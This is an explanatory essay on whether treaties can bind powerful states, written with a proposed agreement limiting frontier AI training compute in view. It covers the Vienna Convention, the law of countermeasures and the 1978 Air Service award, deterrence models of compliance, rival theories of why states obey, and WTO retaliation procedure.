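# Whether binding treaties can hold powerful states to their commitments, and what enforcement by countermeasures means for an AI agreement

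## How a treaty binds a state, and who may enforce it

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. States use treaties to settle borders, lower tariffs, limit weapons and phase out pollutants, and some researchers now propose treaties to limit the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines an agreement among the NATO members and China that caps the computing power used to train an AI system. The parties would include the most powerful states in the world, and there is no government above them to make them comply. To judge whether a treaty can hold such states to their commitments, we need to distinguish whether it is binding from whether anyone can enforce it, which people often confuse.

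### Binding and enforceable

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, sets out the general rules on making, keeping and ending treaties. A treaty binds a state because that state consented to it. A signature can be enough, but states usually consent to major treaties by ratifying them, which formally confirms that they accept the obligations. Between signing and ratifying, a state's only duty is not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and it can end that duty by making clear that it does not intend to join. A state that never consents has no obligations under the treaty, however many others have joined.

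Once the treaty is in force, Article 26 of the convention obliges the parties to perform it in good faith. Lawyers call this rule *pacta sunt servanda*, "agreements must be kept". Under Article 27, a state cannot justify a breach by pointing to its own domestic law.

A "binding" commitment is therefore one that a state is legally obliged to keep, whether or not anyone can compel it to. Even a much stronger state may be unable to enforce an obligation owed to it. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, ordered Albania to pay damages to Britain. The judgment was binding, but Albania did not pay. According to casebook notes printed with the *Air Services Agreement Case* (1978), the British government seems to have been ready to confiscate Albanian assets in the United Kingdom but could not find any.

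### Why courts and the Security Council leave gaps

A creditor with a judgment from a domestic court can call on bailiffs and police, but between states even getting to court is hard, because an international court can hear a case only if the states concerned have consented to its jurisdiction. States can consent for a single dispute, through a clause in an earlier treaty, or by a standing declaration that accepts the ICJ's jurisdiction, often with conditions. The Vienna Convention itself provides such consent only narrowly. Under Article 66, one party can take another to the ICJ without fresh agreement only when the dispute concerns peremptory norms, the few rules, such as the ban on genocide, from which no treaty may depart. For other disputes about invalidity, termination or suspension, a party can start only a conciliation procedure.

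States accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the World Trade Organization's dispute system by joining the organization (Marceau and Hamaoui, 2013, *Implementation of Recommendations and Rulings in the WTO System*). This jurisdiction still rests on their consent, which they give in advance and only for trade disputes.

The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force without the target's consent. But under Article 27 of the UN Charter, each of the permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto any substantive decision. A member that is party to a dispute must abstain from votes on recommendations for a peaceful settlement, but not from votes on coercive measures, so a permanent member can block sanctions against itself. If a state does not carry out an ICJ judgment, the winning state can turn to the Council under the Charter, but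 a permanent member that lost the case can veto any measure to enforce the judgment. Finke takes the United States to be the leading state in AI and China the next closest, and both hold a veto.

What remains is self-help, meaning enforcement by the wronged state itself.

### What a wronged state may lawfully do

The simplest response to a breach is retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation and so needs no legal justification. A state may expel diplomats, end voluntary aid or restrict contacts. In practice, retorsion works only for a state that has been giving something it did not owe and that the other side would miss.

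A wronged state may also stop performing the treaty that the other side broke. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows this only for a material breach, meaning a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. If the treaty has two parties, the wronged state may suspend or terminate it. If it has more, the other parties may suspend or terminate it by unanimous agreement, while a single party that the breach specially affects may suspend it only between itself and the violator. However, if a breach by one party "radically changes the position of every party", any of the others may suspend its own obligations toward all parties. Disarmament treaties are the standard example, because no state wants to stay disarmed while a rival rearms.

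A state that wants to suspend a treaty must also notify the other parties, give its reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If another party objects, they must look for a peaceful solution. A more basic drawback is that suspending a treaty that limits a dangerous activity frees the state to pursue that activity itself, without bringing the other side any closer to restraint.

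Countermeasures avoid part of that problem. A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that a wronged state may take to press the wrongdoer back into compliance. The treaty stays in force while the countermeasure is in place. A countermeasure may respond to a minor breach, which Article 60 does not cover, and it may involve a different obligation from the one the wrongdoer broke. If a neighbour violates a state's fishing rights, for example, the state could withhold landing rights that it owes the neighbour's airlines.

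The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that the UN charges with codifying international law, set out the conditions in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The same text also circulates as the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), although the Assembly only "took note" of it that December. The articles are not a treaty, but they carry weight because they are regarded as an authoritative restatement of customary law, the rules that grow out of what states do and accept as law. Ngangjoh (2004) shares this view in *Collective Countermeasures and the WTO Dispute Settlement*.

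Under Article 49, in the UN General Assembly text, an injured state may take countermeasures only against a state responsible for a wrongful act, and only to induce it to comply, not to punish it. A state that acts on a mistaken belief that the other side broke the law itself commits a breach. Countermeasures must be temporary and, as far as possible, allow both sides to resume performing their obligations afterwards. The injured state must end them once the wrongdoer complies.

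Before taking countermeasures, the injured state must call on the wrongdoer to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate. It may skip the announcement and the offer when it needs to take urgent steps to preserve its rights. It must suspend its countermeasures if the wrongful act has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides, unless the wrongdoer is not taking part in those proceedings in good faith.

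Countermeasures must also be proportionate. Article 51 of the UN General Assembly text requires them to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake. Even a proportionate countermeasure may not involve the threat or use of force, violate fundamental human rights or interfere with diplomats. A draft AI agreement that lets its parties use force against prohibited projects would therefore need some other legal basis for that force.

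States can agree on stricter rules among themselves, as WTO members have done for trade. Marceau and Hamaoui note that under these rules no member may retaliate on its own authority.

These conditions don't make the parties equal. The notes to the *Air Services Agreement Case* record that many commission members from developing countries feared that powerful states would use a right to countermeasures to pressure weaker ones, "without any prospect of real reciprocity". The commission kept the right but limited it. A second problem matters more for treaties with great powers. If only strong states can impose countermeasures that hurt, a strong violator has little to fear from most of the states it wrongs.

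### States that were not directly injured

One remedy would be to let other states take countermeasures too. If a powerful state breaks a promise it made to fifty others and only one small state suffers, that small state may take countermeasures. International law is unsettled on whether the other forty-nine may do so on its behalf.

Under Article 48 of the commission's text, a state that suffered no injury may still demand that a breach stop if the obligation protects a collective interest of a group to which it belongs, or if the wrongdoer owed the obligation to the international community as a whole. Whether such a state may also take countermeasures is more contentious. Ngangjoh recounts that James Crawford, who led the commission's drafting, proposed in 2000 to allow this when an injured state asks for help because it cannot make the wrongdoer comply alone, and when the breach concerns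 a general interest. Some governments preferred to leave such action to the Security Council, which would have made it subject to the veto again.

The commission left open whether states other than an injured state may take countermeasures. The heading of Article 54 in the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* refers to "measures" by such states, where the headings before it refer to "countermeasures", and the article itself preserves only a right to take "lawful measures". Ngangjoh reads the articles as permitting collective countermeasures, which is more than that wording supports. His best precedent is the *Wimbledon* case of 1923, in which an international court let Poland join proceedings against Germany although Poland had no direct interest of its own. He concedes that the case helps mainly on procedure, and a right to be heard in court does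 not imply a right to break one's own obligations. Later practice has not settled the question. In 2022, states that Russia had not attacked froze the Russian central bank's reserves, and lawyers still disagree about whether the law of countermeasures covers that.

The difficulty is smaller for treaties where a breach changes the position of every party, as in disarmament. The commission's articles treat each party to such a treaty as injured, so each may respond in its own right. An agreement to limit AI might well be of this type, and its drafters could remove any doubt by saying so in the text.

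### A worked example: France, the United States and Pan Am

The most cited award on countermeasures, *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978), arose from a dispute over changing planes in London. The facts below come from the award, as published by the United Nations. A 1946 agreement and notes exchanged in 1960 allowed American airlines to fly from the US west coast to Paris via London.

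In February 1978 Pan American World Airways (Pan Am) told France that it would resume the route on 1 May with six flights a week in each direction, moving passengers in London from a Boeing 747 to a smaller 727. France refused, because the agreement regulated such changes of aircraft only on French and American soil, and France took this to forbid a change in a third country. Pan Am flew anyway, and on 3 May French police surrounded its plane at Orly airport. The captain had to return to London with his passengers still on board.

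The United States proposed binding arbitration the next day. On 9 May its Civil Aeronautics Board ordered two French airlines to file their schedules, the first step towards restricting them. France agreed to arbitration in principle on 13 May and protested against the order. On 31 May the board issued a second order, which would have stopped Air France's three weekly flights between Los Angeles and Paris via Montreal from 12 July, for as long as France kept Pan Am out. The two governments signed an arbitration agreement on 11 July, and the United States never applied the second order. They still asked the arbitrators for a non-binding opinion on whether it had been lawful.

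Judging these events by the 2001 articles involves hindsight, but the commission drew on the award, and most of the articles' conditions are recognisable in it.

The requirement of a prior wrong is the awkward one, because the United States acted on its own reading of the 1946 agreement seven months before anyone had ruled on that reading. The tribunal accepted this, holding that each state establishes its own legal position towards others and may respond to what is a violation "in one State's view". It then assessed the American measures separately from the question of who was right about the planes. On that question it sided with the United States by two votes to one, provided that the service was continuous. Paul Reuter, the dissenting arbitrator, thought that the 1946 agreement had deliberately left the matter open and that Pan Am needed French permission. If one more arbitrator had agreed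 with him, the United States would have been responding to a breach that never happened, by the standard of the 2001 articles.

The notice requirement is less of a problem. The US embassy had asked France to reconsider in March, and the United States offered arbitration five days before the board's first order. The measure was easy to reverse, since it was to last only as long as the French ban, and the United States agreed to cancel it on signing the arbitration agreement. It involved no force. It fell on a French airline, which is acceptable, though a state may not aim a countermeasure at a third state.

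Proportionality was the hardest to judge. The American response affected fewer flights, three a week against six. The tribunal weighed the principle at stake as well as the airlines' losses, because the United States had similar agreements with many other countries. On that basis it found the measures not "clearly disproportionate", but it admitted that neither side had supplied enough evidence and that its assessment was very approximate. Reuter voted with his colleagues on this question but recorded that one might have "serious doubts". A tribunal applying such a loose test will seldom reject a countermeasure unless it is grossly excessive.

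France also argued that the United States should not have acted while the two were negotiating and had arbitration available. The tribunal disagreed, holding that a state may take countermeasures until a tribunal can act, provided the state does everything it can to speed up the arbitration. After that, the state loses the right to start new countermeasures to the extent that the tribunal can order interim protection. The arbitrators acknowledged the danger of escalation and wrote that countermeasures should be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party".

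The timing suggests that the July deadline pushed the two sides to settle. But France had accepted arbitration in principle before the second order existed, so the order may have sped up a settlement that was coming anyway. Conditions also favored a countermeasure, because the breach was plainly visible at Orly, the United States had an equivalent benefit to withhold, and nothing irreversible happened during the legal talks.

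### Leaving instead of breaching

A state that no longer wants to comply may not need to breach, because many treaties let their parties leave. Under the Vienna Convention, a party may withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the others consent. If the treaty has no exit clause and the others do not all consent, a party may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then only on twelve months' notice. A state that withdraws is still responsible for breaches it committed while it was bound. After it leaves, the others can no longer take countermeasures against it for doing what the treaty used to forbid, though they can still use retorsion.

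Finke surveyed exit terms in arms control and environmental treaties, among them the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Paris Agreement. The terms mainly regulate how a single state may leave, and none of the treaties lists conditions under which the whole treaty ends. The NPT and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty require a departing state to disclose the "extraordinary events" that led it to leave. Parties can still dispute whether a withdrawal was valid, as they do with North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT.

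The notice period gives the other parties time to change the leaving state's mind or to prepare. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement, which is roughly the fastest that anyone has so far built out a frontier data centre. Four months is at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements he cites, so most of them require longer notice.

Article 62 of the convention offers another way out of a treaty when circumstances change fundamentally. The conditions are strict. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. Finke thinks the article might apply if a state outside an AI agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. It is doubtful that it would, because negotiators would surely have discussed that danger and therefore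 foreseen it.

An easy exit also weakens any courts there are. Bradley suggests in *International Air Cargo Service* that governments avoided arbitrating air-service disputes perhaps mainly because the loser could end the agreement on twelve months' notice, and the winner would then lose what it had gained. Yet a treaty with no exit may deter powerful states from joining, or leave those that do join with no way out except breach.

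### Two meanings of "private"

The loose term "private countermeasures" can mean that states enforce treaties themselves, each acting on its own behalf without a public authority. It can also mean that private parties enforce them, as when a company takes a state to arbitration or a creditor goes after the state's property in national courts.

Both the airline and its government acted in the Pan Am dispute. On 18 May 1978 Pan Am asked the Administrative Tribunal of Paris to annul the French refusal under French law, and in July that court declined to suspend the refusal while the case was pending. The United States government acted through the Civil Aeronautics Board, whose order withheld flights that the 1946 agreement entitled French airlines to operate. France argued that Pan Am had to exhaust its remedies in the French courts before the United States could go to arbitration, but the arbitral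 tribunal unanimously rejected this objection.

Legally, only the government's order could be a countermeasure. The 2001 articles reserve countermeasures to injured states because a countermeasure suspends an obligation that the injured state owes to the wrongdoer. Pan Am owed France nothing under the 1946 agreement, so it had no obligation to suspend. A company can sue or try to seize assets where the law allows, and sometimes that hurts a state more than anything another government is willing to do. But the company needs a court or tribunal with jurisdiction over the state, which again depends on consent or on national law.

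## The argument that all enforcement works by raising costs

A state can usually continue its breach despite a countermeasure. France could have kept Pan Am out of Paris for as long as it was willing to lose Air France's flights to Los Angeles. One reply is that domestic law has the same weakness. A law against burglary deters most people because burglars may go to prison, but it does not make burglary impossible. On this argument, courts backed by police and states imposing sanctions both work by making violators worse off than if they had complied.

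If that is right, the lack of a world government matters less than it first appears. A treaty could hold even a great power to its commitments if the other parties can penalize a breach heavily enough.

### Fines, prisons and sanctions

A parking fine works much like a trade sanction. It puts a price on a forbidden act, and a driver who is rich or in a hurry may decide to pay it. But Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Outcasting*, describe domestic law as a chain of rules in which each rule enforces the one before. The first forbids parking in front of a fire hydrant, and the next makes the offender pay a ticket. A further rule lets officials impound the car if the ticket goes unpaid, at which point the driver's willingness to pay no longer matters.

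Prison also takes away the ability to offend, since a burglar in a cell cannot break into houses. So even domestic enforcement does not work entirely by raising costs. The argument fits international enforcement better, because sanctions mostly leave the target free to continue if it will accept the loss. Military force can sometimes destroy what a state has built in breach of a treaty, but the law of countermeasures excludes force.

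The comparison also fails because enforcing a treaty can hurt the enforcer. A state that cuts off trade with a violator loses that trade too, whereas a judge loses nothing by fining a burglar. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) adds that each state has less reason to punish as a treaty gains members, because it can leave the work to others. Unlike a burglar facing the police, a great power may well be stronger than the states it has wronged.

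### What "against its own interests" means

People who doubt that treaties can hold powerful states often say that no state will act against its own interests. "Interests" can mean what a state gains from a single act, or what it gains overall once other states have responded. Suppose a government has promised to keep a steel tariff low, but its steelmakers would profit at once if it raised the tariff. Considered on its own, raising the tariff is in the government's interest. But if its trading partners would respond by shutting out its farmers for several years, keeping the promise may be in its overall interest, even though it gives up the short-term gain.

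The doubters' claim is therefore either false or close to empty, depending on what "interests" means. If it means short-term interests, the claim is false, because states act against those whenever a threat of retaliation works. If it means overall interests, the claim is close to empty, because any effective penalty makes compliance serve the state's overall interests. It is more useful to ask how large the penalty has to be.

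### The condition for compliance

The principle comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*. A punishment must hurt the violator at least as much as the violator could gain. It does not have to match the harm to the victim. In simplified form, a state has reason to comply if

g ≤ p·L·(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

Here g is the state's total gain from the breach, and p is the chance that others detect it. L is what the state loses in each period of punishment, and n is the number of periods. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the state gives to the next period compared with this one. Losses two periods away get weight δ², and the weight keeps shrinking for later losses.

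In a hypothetical example, g = 10, p = 0.8, L = 4 and δ = 0.95. One period of punishment is an expected loss to the state of 0.8 × 4 × 0.95 = 3.04, discounted to when it decides. Three periods add up to 8.67, which is less than 10, so the state still does better by breaching. Four periods add up to 11.28, so it does better by complying. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Periods of punishment needed |
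|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Chance of detection falls from 0.8 to 0.4 | 8 |
| Gain from the breach rises from 10 to 20 | 8 |
| Weight on the next period falls from 0.95 to 0.8 | 7 |
| Weight on the next period falls from 0.95 to 0.7 | No length is enough |

In this example, poor detection weakens deterrence as much as doubling the temptation does. The last row applies to governments that look no further than the next election. With a weight of 0.7, even endless punishment amounts to a loss of only about 7.5 for the state, so the other parties would have to impose a larger loss in each period to deter it.

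The condition also assumes that other states punish every breach they detect, but they may leave a breach unpunished if they depend on the violator. Punishing only half the breaches they detect has the same effect as halving p, and the example again needs eight periods. Downs points out that a state may also retaliate against a breach that never happened and set off a round of counter-retaliation. States can guard against this by demanding more evidence before they act, but then more real breaches will go unpunished. Finally, the calculation assumes that the violator can still be punished afterwards, which would be false if the breach made it strong enough to ignore everyone else.

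The law of countermeasures fits this condition badly, because it limits the response mainly by the victim's injury, while deterrence depends on the violator's gain. If a state gains 10 from a breach that does 6 in harm to its victim, a countermeasure that does 6 in harm is easy to defend as proportionate but too small to deter. Countermeasures must also stop once the violator complies, which gives the violator a good deal of control over n.

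### How deep a treaty can go

Downs and his co-authors applied this reasoning to tariffs. In their model, two states would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty. A treaty cuts both tariffs by the same percentage. Either state can then cheat by raising its tariff while the other keeps its tariff low, and the other responds by returning to the high tariff for some number of periods. The discount factor is 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5%.

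In this model, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs two periods of punishment to hold, and deeper cuts need longer punishment. If the punishment lasts forever, the two states can sustain a cut of at most 37.19%.

The limit exists because the only punishment for cheating is losing the treaty. As the tariff cuts get deeper, the treaty becomes more valuable to both sides, but the temptation to cheat grows faster. Beyond 37.19%, one period of cheating is worth more than all the future benefits the cheater would lose. The exact figure depends on the payoffs assumed in the model and is not an estimate of how far real tariffs can fall. More generally, a treaty whose only sanction is its own collapse can sustain only limited commitments. To sustain deeper ones, the parties have to put something else at risk, such as trade or aid from outside the treaty.

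Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Some treaties need no enforcement. Under an agreement on how ships handle emergencies at sea, for example, nobody gains by using different procedures from everyone else. Enforcement matters when each state would like the others to comply while it cheats, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

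Governments may also set weak penalties on purpose. Downs uses this idea to explain the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governed world trade before the WTO. Political leaders expected to benefit from open trade in most years, but they knew that in a severe recession they might badly want to protect an industry, and they could not predict when. So they agreed to penalties high enough to discourage routine cheating but low enough to accept in an emergency. If this is right, states negotiated for some of the weakness in enforcement, and powerful states have the most say in such negotiations.

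### The orchestra and the selection problem

States seem to keep most of their treaties, and they seldom punish one another for breaking them. Downs and his co-authors use a story about school orchestras to argue that this doesn't show punishment is unnecessary.

A school board member has cut the music budget, and a teacher complains that the orchestras will suffer. The board member goes to fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a neighbouring district that kept its funding, and counts the mistakes. She hears few in either district, although her orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But she hasn't checked which pieces the orchestras played. An orchestra that can't rehearse will play Haydn instead of Mahler, and playing an easy piece cleanly is little evidence that it could manage a hard one.

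States choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating rules that they expect the parties to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore mean that states keep their promises without enforcement, or that they promise little where enforcement is weak. Because of this selection problem, a count of kept treaties cannot show whether states would also keep more demanding ones.

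Full compliance with a treaty does not show that the treaty works. The parties to the whaling convention fully respected the quotas that its commission set, but whale numbers crashed because the quotas were too high. The example comes from *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), which takes the other side of the debate about enforcement.

Arms control gives more mixed support. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic missiles, in 1972, froze land-based launchers at the numbers the two sides already had or were building. Its successor, SALT II, left room for 50 to 70% more nuclear weapons. Both fit the idea that states make shallow treaties when they lack strong enforcement. But the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF) abolished a whole class of missiles, and the START agreement cut warheads by about 40%, though neither had enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply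 that these cuts reflect the end of the Soviet system more than the treaties themselves. That explanation works for START, signed in 1991, but less well for INF, signed in 1987, when few people expected the Soviet Union to collapse. A better reply might be that each side could rearm if the other cheated, which is a strong penalty even if it isn't written into the treaty.

### Breaches that nobody planned

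Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes reject the idea that governments weigh up each breach. They are the best-known members of what critics call the managerial school, which treats most breaches as problems to manage. They argue that states usually fail to comply because a treaty is ambiguous, because they lack the money, staff or control to carry it out, or because the changes it requires take time. Their remedies are to settle disputes about what a treaty means, help states that are struggling to comply, and make every state's conduct visible.

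They also give reasons why governments comply without weighing costs and benefits. Decisions take time and staff, so ministries tend to follow an existing rule unless something important has changed. Negotiators have usually shaped the treaty to suit their states, and a government may learn during the negotiations what its longer-term interests are. Officials also feel obliged to obey the law, much as individuals do.

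To illustrate the last point, they imagine the Soviet Union building a missile defence system during the Cold War. The United States would have made a limited response if no treaty had banned such systems, but because one did, building the system would have provoked hostility on every issue and damaged relations for years. They offer this as evidence that legal norms matter. It also fits the cost argument, since the treaty's effect in the example is to worsen the consequences of building the system.

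The managerial account is most convincing for poor or badly organised states. A ministry without a laboratory cannot measure emissions, even under threat. Raising L in the condition therefore does not make a state comply if it is unable to.

The account is weaker for rich states. Under GATT, the European Community illegally subsidised its oilseed producers, the United States restricted sugar imports and Japan restricted beef and citrus. All three had capable officials, and Downs and colleagues attribute such breaches to domestic interest groups. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 left terms like "naval base" undefined, so some disputes about Japanese fortifications may have been honest. But the Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* were each about 20% larger than announced, and their navies would have known this. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that they selected these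 counterexamples, so the cases don't show what share of all breaches is deliberate.

Downs later argued that even ambiguity and incapacity may be deliberate. Negotiators sometimes leave a clause vague because they cannot agree on a clear one, and a government can fail to fund the office that would carry out an unwelcome treaty. He suggests that if vague wording were an innocent cause of breaches, states would be keen to clarify it once a dispute arose and would usually succeed, whereas if it covered a real disagreement, new talks would stall as the old ones did.

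The history of oil pollution at sea partly supports both sides. From 1954 to 1978, treaty rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge, but tankers discharged between three and thirty times the legal limit. Rules agreed in 1978 required tankers to install separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. The managerial school can fairly claim this as a success for transparency, because an inspector in port can see that a tank is missing, whereas a discharge in mid-ocean is hard to trace to a ship. But ports could now also detain a ship without the right certificate. Detention cost the operator some $20,000 a day, far more than a typical fine. Because the new rules raised both p and L, we cannot tell from this case which did more to improve compliance.

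### Convenience and reputation

*The Limits of International Law* (Goldsmith and Posner, 2005) argues that international law results from states pursuing their interests and does not pull them towards complying against those interests. Goldsmith and Posner accept that a state may keep a treaty because it fears retaliation or a loss of reputation. So by interests they must mean overall interests, which include avoiding those consequences, and on that reading they agree with the cost argument.

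They think treaties can sustain some cooperation between two states, but they doubt that violators face high enough costs for treaties to solve genuine collective problems among many. This is a serious objection, because punishing a violator benefits the whole group and each member would prefer that someone else do it. Members may still punish violators, but they need a reason to.

Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, replies that Goldsmith and Posner dismiss reputation too quickly. They argue, among other things, that a state has several reputations, such as a good one in trade and a poor one on the environment, and that other concerns often matter more. Guzman agrees with both points but thinks neither refutes his view, because he treats reputation as one factor among several that will sometimes be decisive.

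In Guzman's model, a good reputation is valuable because other states give more in exchange for a promise they trust. They judge a state by how much it will sacrifice to keep its word. Suppose, for illustration, that they expect a state with a good reputation to comply when complying costs it up to 8, and a state with a bad reputation only up to 3. If each breaks a treaty that would have cost it 5 to keep, the first state's reputation suffers but the second's does not, because nobody expected it to comply. Keeping an easy promise doesn't improve a state's reputation either. Guzman's example is a non-aggression pact between Iceland and Lesotho.

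Now suppose that complying would cost 12. Everyone expects both states to break the treaty, so neither loses reputation when it does. Reputation therefore deters breaches least when the temptation is greatest, which is a problem for anyone who relies on it to enforce a deep treaty. A great power negotiates constantly and has many future deals to protect, but if others already expect it to ignore inconvenient rules, one more breach will not surprise them.

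Guzman's wider theory adds reciprocity, where the other parties stop performing the same treaty, and retaliation, where they impose a further loss. Retaliation can still hurt a violator after reputation has stopped mattering, but it also imposes a loss on the state that retaliates. In *The Promise of International Law* (2006), his review of Goldsmith and Posner's book, he argues that there is no theoretical reason to think international law is ineffective among many states. That answers the claim that such law must fail, but it doesn't establish how often it does.

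### Rules that enter domestic law

In *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997), the American legal scholar Harold Koh describes a process in which governments, companies and campaigners argue about an international rule, courts or other bodies interpret it, and it gradually becomes part of domestic law and official habit. An official may then follow the rule because it is the law at home, without thinking about foreign retaliation.

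Enforcement through domestic courts could matter a great deal for powerful states, because a US court can order a US agency to act even though a foreign government may be unable to hurt the United States. The European Union has taken this process especially far. Its members let European law take effect within their own legal systems, and they strengthened the European Court's powers around the time they agreed on closer integration. Downs and colleagues count this as enforcement, and domestic courts and officials back it.

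Koh's theory works best where courts can rule against the government and the government obeys. Where the ruling party controls the courts, a rule can become law and change little. A legislature can also repeal a rule it has adopted, especially when the rule blocks something the country badly wants. Koh explains well why routine compliance persists, but he gives less reason to expect compliance in a crisis.

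### Exclusion from the benefits of cooperation

Hathaway and Shapiro accept the sceptics' view, at least for the sake of argument, that law needs enforcement, but they deny that it needs police. They argue that law can instead be enforced by "outcasting", which means shutting a violator out of the benefits of cooperation. Iceland and the church relied on outcasting in the Middle Ages, and the two find it throughout modern international law, from trade to the postal service. International bodies often make or apply the rules, and states carry out the exclusion.

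Outcasting is simplest when those who impose it control the benefit they withhold. A state can refuse to buy a violator's oil without the violator's cooperation. Outcasting is harder when the violator must obey the exclusion. If a port forbids a substandard tanker to sail and the crew sails anyway, the port has to use force or give up.

Exclusion also works only if the violator still receives benefits that other states can withdraw. Hathaway and Shapiro give the example of Burma in 2011, which sanctions had already isolated so thoroughly that few such benefits were left. Great powers present the opposite problem, because the more a state contributes to a common system, the more everyone loses by expelling it and the more tempting it is to overlook the breach. In terms of the condition, a large L for the violator comes with a large loss for the punishers.

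Treaties can reduce this difficulty by obliging every member to join in the exclusion, so that no victim has to act alone. They can also create benefits that only members enjoy. Neither measure removes the burden on the states that punish, though sharing it among many states may make it bearable.

### Whether the argument can be tested

A state that complies because it fears losing trade is responding to a cost, but one could say the same of a state that fears embarrassment or a minister who would be ashamed to break a promise. Downs's definition of punishment is nearly this broad. It covers any threatened action that offsets what a violator would gain, whether by imposing a loss or withdrawing a benefit. Used this broadly, the argument risks explaining every outcome, because one can always infer from whether a state complied that the cost was or wasn't high enough.

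Chayes and Chayes make this objection. They argue that no calculation can give a "nontautological" answer to whether a state kept its treaties only when that was in its interest. They think their own assumption, that states tend to comply, is just as impossible to prove. For example, Iraq had never violated its borders with Turkey, Jordan or Saudi Arabia before it invaded Iran and Kuwait, and nobody can say how many respected borders outweigh two invasions. So they choose the assumption they consider more helpful for improving compliance.

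*International Law Again, Part II*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, makes a similar complaint about a later book by Eric Posner. Posner describes the national interest as a combination of security, wealth and similar goods, and the post objects that this notion is too vague to explain much about what states do.

The argument can be tested if we decide what counts as a cost before looking at what the state did. If we count only losses that other states impose or threaten, such as lost trade, aid or access, then compliance should fall when inspectors leave, when the gain from a breach grows, or when the other parties lose the means to retaliate. Deeper treaties should also come with stronger enforcement, and Downs reports such a pattern for environmental agreements. He says it would count against his view to show that enforcement is unrelated to depth, or that states keep deep treaties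 of the prisoner's dilemma type equally well with and without enforcement.

The rarity of punishment does not show whether states comply because they fear it. States might seldom punish because the threat is unnecessary, or because it works so well that nobody has to carry it out. Theories based on habit and obligation are also hard to test, because they predict that states will comply even where nobody could catch them cheating, and nobody can count undetected breaches.

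In its testable form, the argument covers deliberate breaches by governments that know what a treaty requires and are able to comply. It applies less to a poor state that fails to comply because its ministry is understaffed. But great powers have plenty of lawyers and officials, so when one of them breaks an important treaty, the breach is more likely to be deliberate.

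## Trade retaliation against the United States: steel, cotton and online gambling

Trade law offers some of the best evidence on whether countermeasures work against a powerful state. A state that wins a case at the WTO may eventually withdraw trade benefits from the loser, which is called retaliation. The rulings and the sums involved are public. The United States lost three cases that ended very differently. It dropped its steel tariffs after less than two years. It paid Brazil so that it could keep subsidising American cotton growers. Antigua and Barbuda, a small Caribbean state that won a case over online gambling, has received nothing.

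### From complaint to retaliation

Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, a state with a complaint must first hold talks with the other side. If they have not settled the matter within 60 days, the complaining state can ask for a panel, usually of three trade experts, to decide whether the other side has broken the rules. In principle, either side may then appeal on points of law, but the United States has blocked appointments to the appeals body for six years (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*).

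The WTO's members decide together, as the Dispute Settlement Body, whether to set up a panel, adopt a ruling or authorise retaliation. Under GATT they needed consensus, so the losing state could veto a ruling against itself. Ali (2003), in *Non-Compliance and Ultimate Remedies Under the WTO Dispute Settlement System*, describes how the United States used this veto to stop the European Community from retaliating in the Superfund dispute. Under the WTO, each step goes ahead unless every member present, including the state that won, agrees to stop it. An accused state can still delay a panel by one meeting, as the United States did when Brazil challenged its tariffs, according to McLoone (2026), in *US Blocks WTO Review Of Sweeping Tariffs On Brazil*.

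A state that loses a case must bring its conduct into line with the rules. If it cannot do so at once, it gets a "reasonable period of time", normally no more than 15 months. An arbitrator sets the period if the two sides cannot agree on it. If they disagree about whether the losing state has complied, a panel decides, and it is the original panel if possible.

Retaliation under Article 22 is the last step. When the period for compliance runs out, the winner can ask the loser to negotiate compensation, usually lower trade barriers on other products, but the loser does not have to grant any. If they reach no agreement within 20 days, the winner may request authority to suspend "concessions or other obligations". Article 22.4 requires the amount to be "equivalent" to the harm that the breach does to the winner. If the loser objects to the amount, arbitrators set it, and their decision is final.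 States still use Article 22, and EEAS's *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting* (2026) records the European Union's objection to Indonesia's request to retaliate against it.

The WTO collects no fine. Its role ends when its members authorise the winner to do something that would otherwise break the rules, such as charge a 100% duty on the loser's motorcycles. The winning government then has to carry out the measure itself and bear whatever harm it does at home. It must wait for permission before it retaliates, and Article 23 forbids members even to decide for themselves that another member has broken the rules. The order that the United States made against Air France in 1978, before any tribunal had ruled, would therefore have been unlawful under this system.

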